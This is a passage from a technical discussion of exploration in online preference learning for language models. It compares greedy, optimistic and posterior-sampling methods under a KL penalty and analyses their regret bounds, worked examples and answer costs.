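$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,a)}}{\sum_{a'}\pi_0(a' \mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,a')}}$$

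for a response $a$ to a prompt $x$. A greedy method puts its estimated reward into this formula. The resulting policy is still random, because it reweights the reference policy's responses instead of always choosing the top one.

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The factor $e^{\eta R}$ is then between 1 and $e^\eta$, and so is the denominator, which is an average of such factors. Every response therefore keeps at least $e^{-\eta}$ times its probability under the reference policy, however badly the agent underrates it. If the reference policy writes a response 1% of the time, the greedy policy writes it on average at least once in about 270 attempts at $\eta = 1$. This lower bound falls to once in about 15,000 attempts at $\eta = 5$ and once in about 2.2 million at $\eta = 10$.

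Wu and colleagues' algorithm also uses the reference policy $\pi_0$ directly. In each round, it draws one response from the greedy policy and the other from $\pi_0$, so it never stops collecting evidence about responses it currently underrates.

### Why the regret is logarithmic

The penalty also reduces the harm from small errors in the reward. Suppose a robot's reference policy takes gravel and grass equally often, gravel's reward is higher by 1, and $\eta = 1$. The best regularised policy takes gravel 73.1% of the time. If the robot overestimates the difference by 0.2, it takes gravel 76.9% of the time and loses 0.0037 in $J$. If it overestimates by 0.1, it loses 0.0010. Halving the error divides the loss by about four, because $J$ is nearly flat around the best policy.

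After $t$ informative answers, the estimation error is typically proportional to $1/\sqrt t$. A loss proportional to the error would add up to about $2\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, while a loss proportional to its square adds up to about $\log T$. For $T = 10{,}000$ and a constant of 1, the totals are about 200 and 10. Wu and colleagues proved a regret bound of order

$$e^{\eta}\, d\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

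which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $d$ measures how long new comparisons can keep revealing differences between them.

This regret leaves out part of the loss from exploring. It includes the greedy policy's loss but not that of the second response, which comes from the reference policy in every round. Novoseller and colleagues counted both trajectories. By their definition, the regret here would grow in proportion to $T$, because the reference policy never improves. Leaving out the second response's loss is reasonable if paid raters compare the responses and users see only the greedy policy's output.

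Under the logistic link at temperature 1, rewards must span at least 4.6 to represent a 99% preference, so a range from 0 to 1 is too narrow. With a span of 4.6, the lowest possible ratio to the reference policy is $e^{-4.6\eta}$, which is 1 in 99 at $\eta = 1$ and about 1 in $10^{20}$ at $\eta = 10$. The agent can't avoid this by shrinking the rewards, because the link ties their scale to people's choices.

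### Counting only the best response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proved a bound that looks stronger because it uses a different measure of regret. This measure counts only errors in the response that the learned reward model ranks first. It leaves out errors in the probabilities of other responses, as well as the random responses that the agent generates while it learns. Under certain assumptions, the total regret of greedy online training by this measure stays below a fixed limit, however long training lasts.

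The proof assumes that the best response to every prompt beats all others by at least a fixed margin. Under this assumption, a reward model that ranks a wrong response first on enough prompts to matter predicts people's choices worse than the true reward does, by at least a fixed amount. The probability that such a model fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of choices collected. The losses therefore shrink exponentially, and their sum is finite.

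If centred rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, the regret bound for pairwise comparisons grows at least as fast as $e^{8\eta B}$. At $B = 1$, this factor is about 3,000 for $\eta = 1$ and 26 billion for $\eta = 3$. In Kang's simulation with six possible responses, regret levelled off after about 100 rounds at $\eta = 1$, 2 and 3, so the bound is a poor guide to how many answers an agent needs.

Three assumptions do most of the work:

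- *Realisability* means that the true reward is among the functions the reward model can represent. Wu and colleagues also need this. Without it, the fit can settle on the wrong best response and lose reward in every later round.
- The *margin* rules out near-ties, although a language model can easily write two responses that differ by one unimportant word. Even for the simulation, Kang's program had to try 47 random problems before it found one with a gap of at least 0.2 in all 20,000 contexts.
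- *Support* means that the best response counts only if the reference policy can produce it. Nearly every text has some probability under a language model, but a response with a probability of $10^{-30}$ will never appear in training. In the experiments of Asghari and colleagues, the language model drew each word or word fragment from its five most likely options while collecting comparisons, so it could not produce some responses at all.

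### Tilted sampling

*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, October 2026) shows more precisely what uncertainty adds when a learner tries to match the reweighted policy above without knowing the reward. It compares greedy methods with posterior sampling and with an optimistic method, which uses the highest plausible reward for each response. Posterior sampling draws one reward function, puts it into the formula for $\pi$ and samples a response from the result. As $\eta$ grows, this becomes ordinary Thompson sampling.

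Their bounds depend on the *confidence width* $w_t$, the gap between the highest and lowest plausible reward of the response chosen in round $t$. Optimism and posterior sampling have both a bound proportional to the sum of the widths, which does not depend on $\eta$, and a bound proportional to $\eta$ times the sum of the squared widths. Greedy methods have only the second bound, with an extra factor of $e^{\eta C}$, where $C$ is the range of the rewards.

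Let $D$ measure the complexity of the set of reward functions. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are $\min(\sqrt{DT},\, \eta D)$ for optimism and posterior sampling, and $\eta\, e^{\eta C} D$ for greedy methods. The table uses $D = 100$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $C = 1$.

| $\eta$ | Optimism or posterior sampling | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 272 |
| 3 | 300 | 6,026 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 22 million |
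| 100 | 1,000 | $2.7 \times 10^{47}$ |

No method can lose more than $2C$ per round, or 20,000 in total, so the last two greedy bounds are uninformative. Uncertainty estimates improve the guarantee only slightly when the penalty is strong, but when it is weak, only the methods that use them have a useful guarantee.

A weak bound doesn't prove that greedy sampling performs badly, and Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh leave open how low the regret could be for a given $T$ and $\eta$. In the limit where the penalty disappears, however, greedy methods can fail by repeating a well-understood response and never trying a better one whose reward they underestimate. The analysis assumes that the learner observes noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons and can sample exactly from the reweighted policy.

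Small simulations with comparisons are consistent with this. At $\eta = 1$, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimism. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with other penalties. Greedy sampling was again competitive, though a method designed to explore did better. They attribute greedy sampling's performance to the randomness of the regularised policy.

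### Where the two sides conflict

Boltzmann exploration in the 2024 experiments is nearly the same as greedy sampling in the theory, because drawing 100 responses from the original model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\tau}$ approximates the formula for $\pi$ with $\eta = 1/\tau$. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that small values of $\tau$, and therefore large values of $\eta$, worked best. The greedy guarantee is weakest when $\eta$ is large, so double Thompson sampling's large advantage over greedy sampling doesn't contradict the theorem. The reward model was also deliberately much simpler than the simulator, so realisability probably failed as well.

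A tenfold saving can also occur when two methods converge at the same rate. If one method's loss falls as $1/n$ and another's as $10/n$, the second needs ten times as many answers to reach any given loss. Logarithmic regret bounds leave out such constant factors, which matter to a developer who pays for the answers.

The projected thousandfold gain is harder to reconcile with the theory. Wu and colleagues proved that greedy training on a fixed set of comparisons needs a number of answers proportional to $1/\epsilon$ to get within $\epsilon$ of the best regularised policy, provided the data cover the reference policy's responses. Their online bound implies the same dependence on $\epsilon$. If both rates are accurate, the advantage of exploring should level off at some constant, but Asghari and colleagues project that it will keep growing.

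One possible explanation is that the two groups penalise distance from different models. In the theorem, the penalty is for distance from the original language model, which guarantees every response a minimum probability. Asghari and colleagues penalise distance from a moving average of the language model's own recent weights. Over many updates, the policy can therefore move far from the original model, so comparisons of the original model's responses become less relevant and a good response can become vanishingly rare. Exploration guided by uncertainty might then have a growing advantage, but testing this would require a fixed reference policy and the same selection rules.

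Better uncertainty estimates alone can't show whether uncertainty-guided exploration helps in language models. *RewardUQ* left out policy training to judge the estimates by themselves, so its rankings don't show which estimate would most reduce the number of answers needed.

Whether exploration pays also depends on the price of an answer. Suppose that selecting questions makes the computation for each answer 20 times as expensive, as Oh and colleagues measured for their method. If it also cut the number of answers needed to a tenth, it would save money as long as the ordinary computation per answer cost less than 90% of the answer's price. That is likely when experts supply the answers, but less so when another language model does. If it only halved the number of answers, the ordinary computation would have to cost less than an eighteenth of the answer's price. The ensemble method of Asghari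 and colleagues should save money with a smaller reduction in answers, because it adds less than 5% to the number of parameters and their online method without uncertainty already generates 16 responses per prompt.
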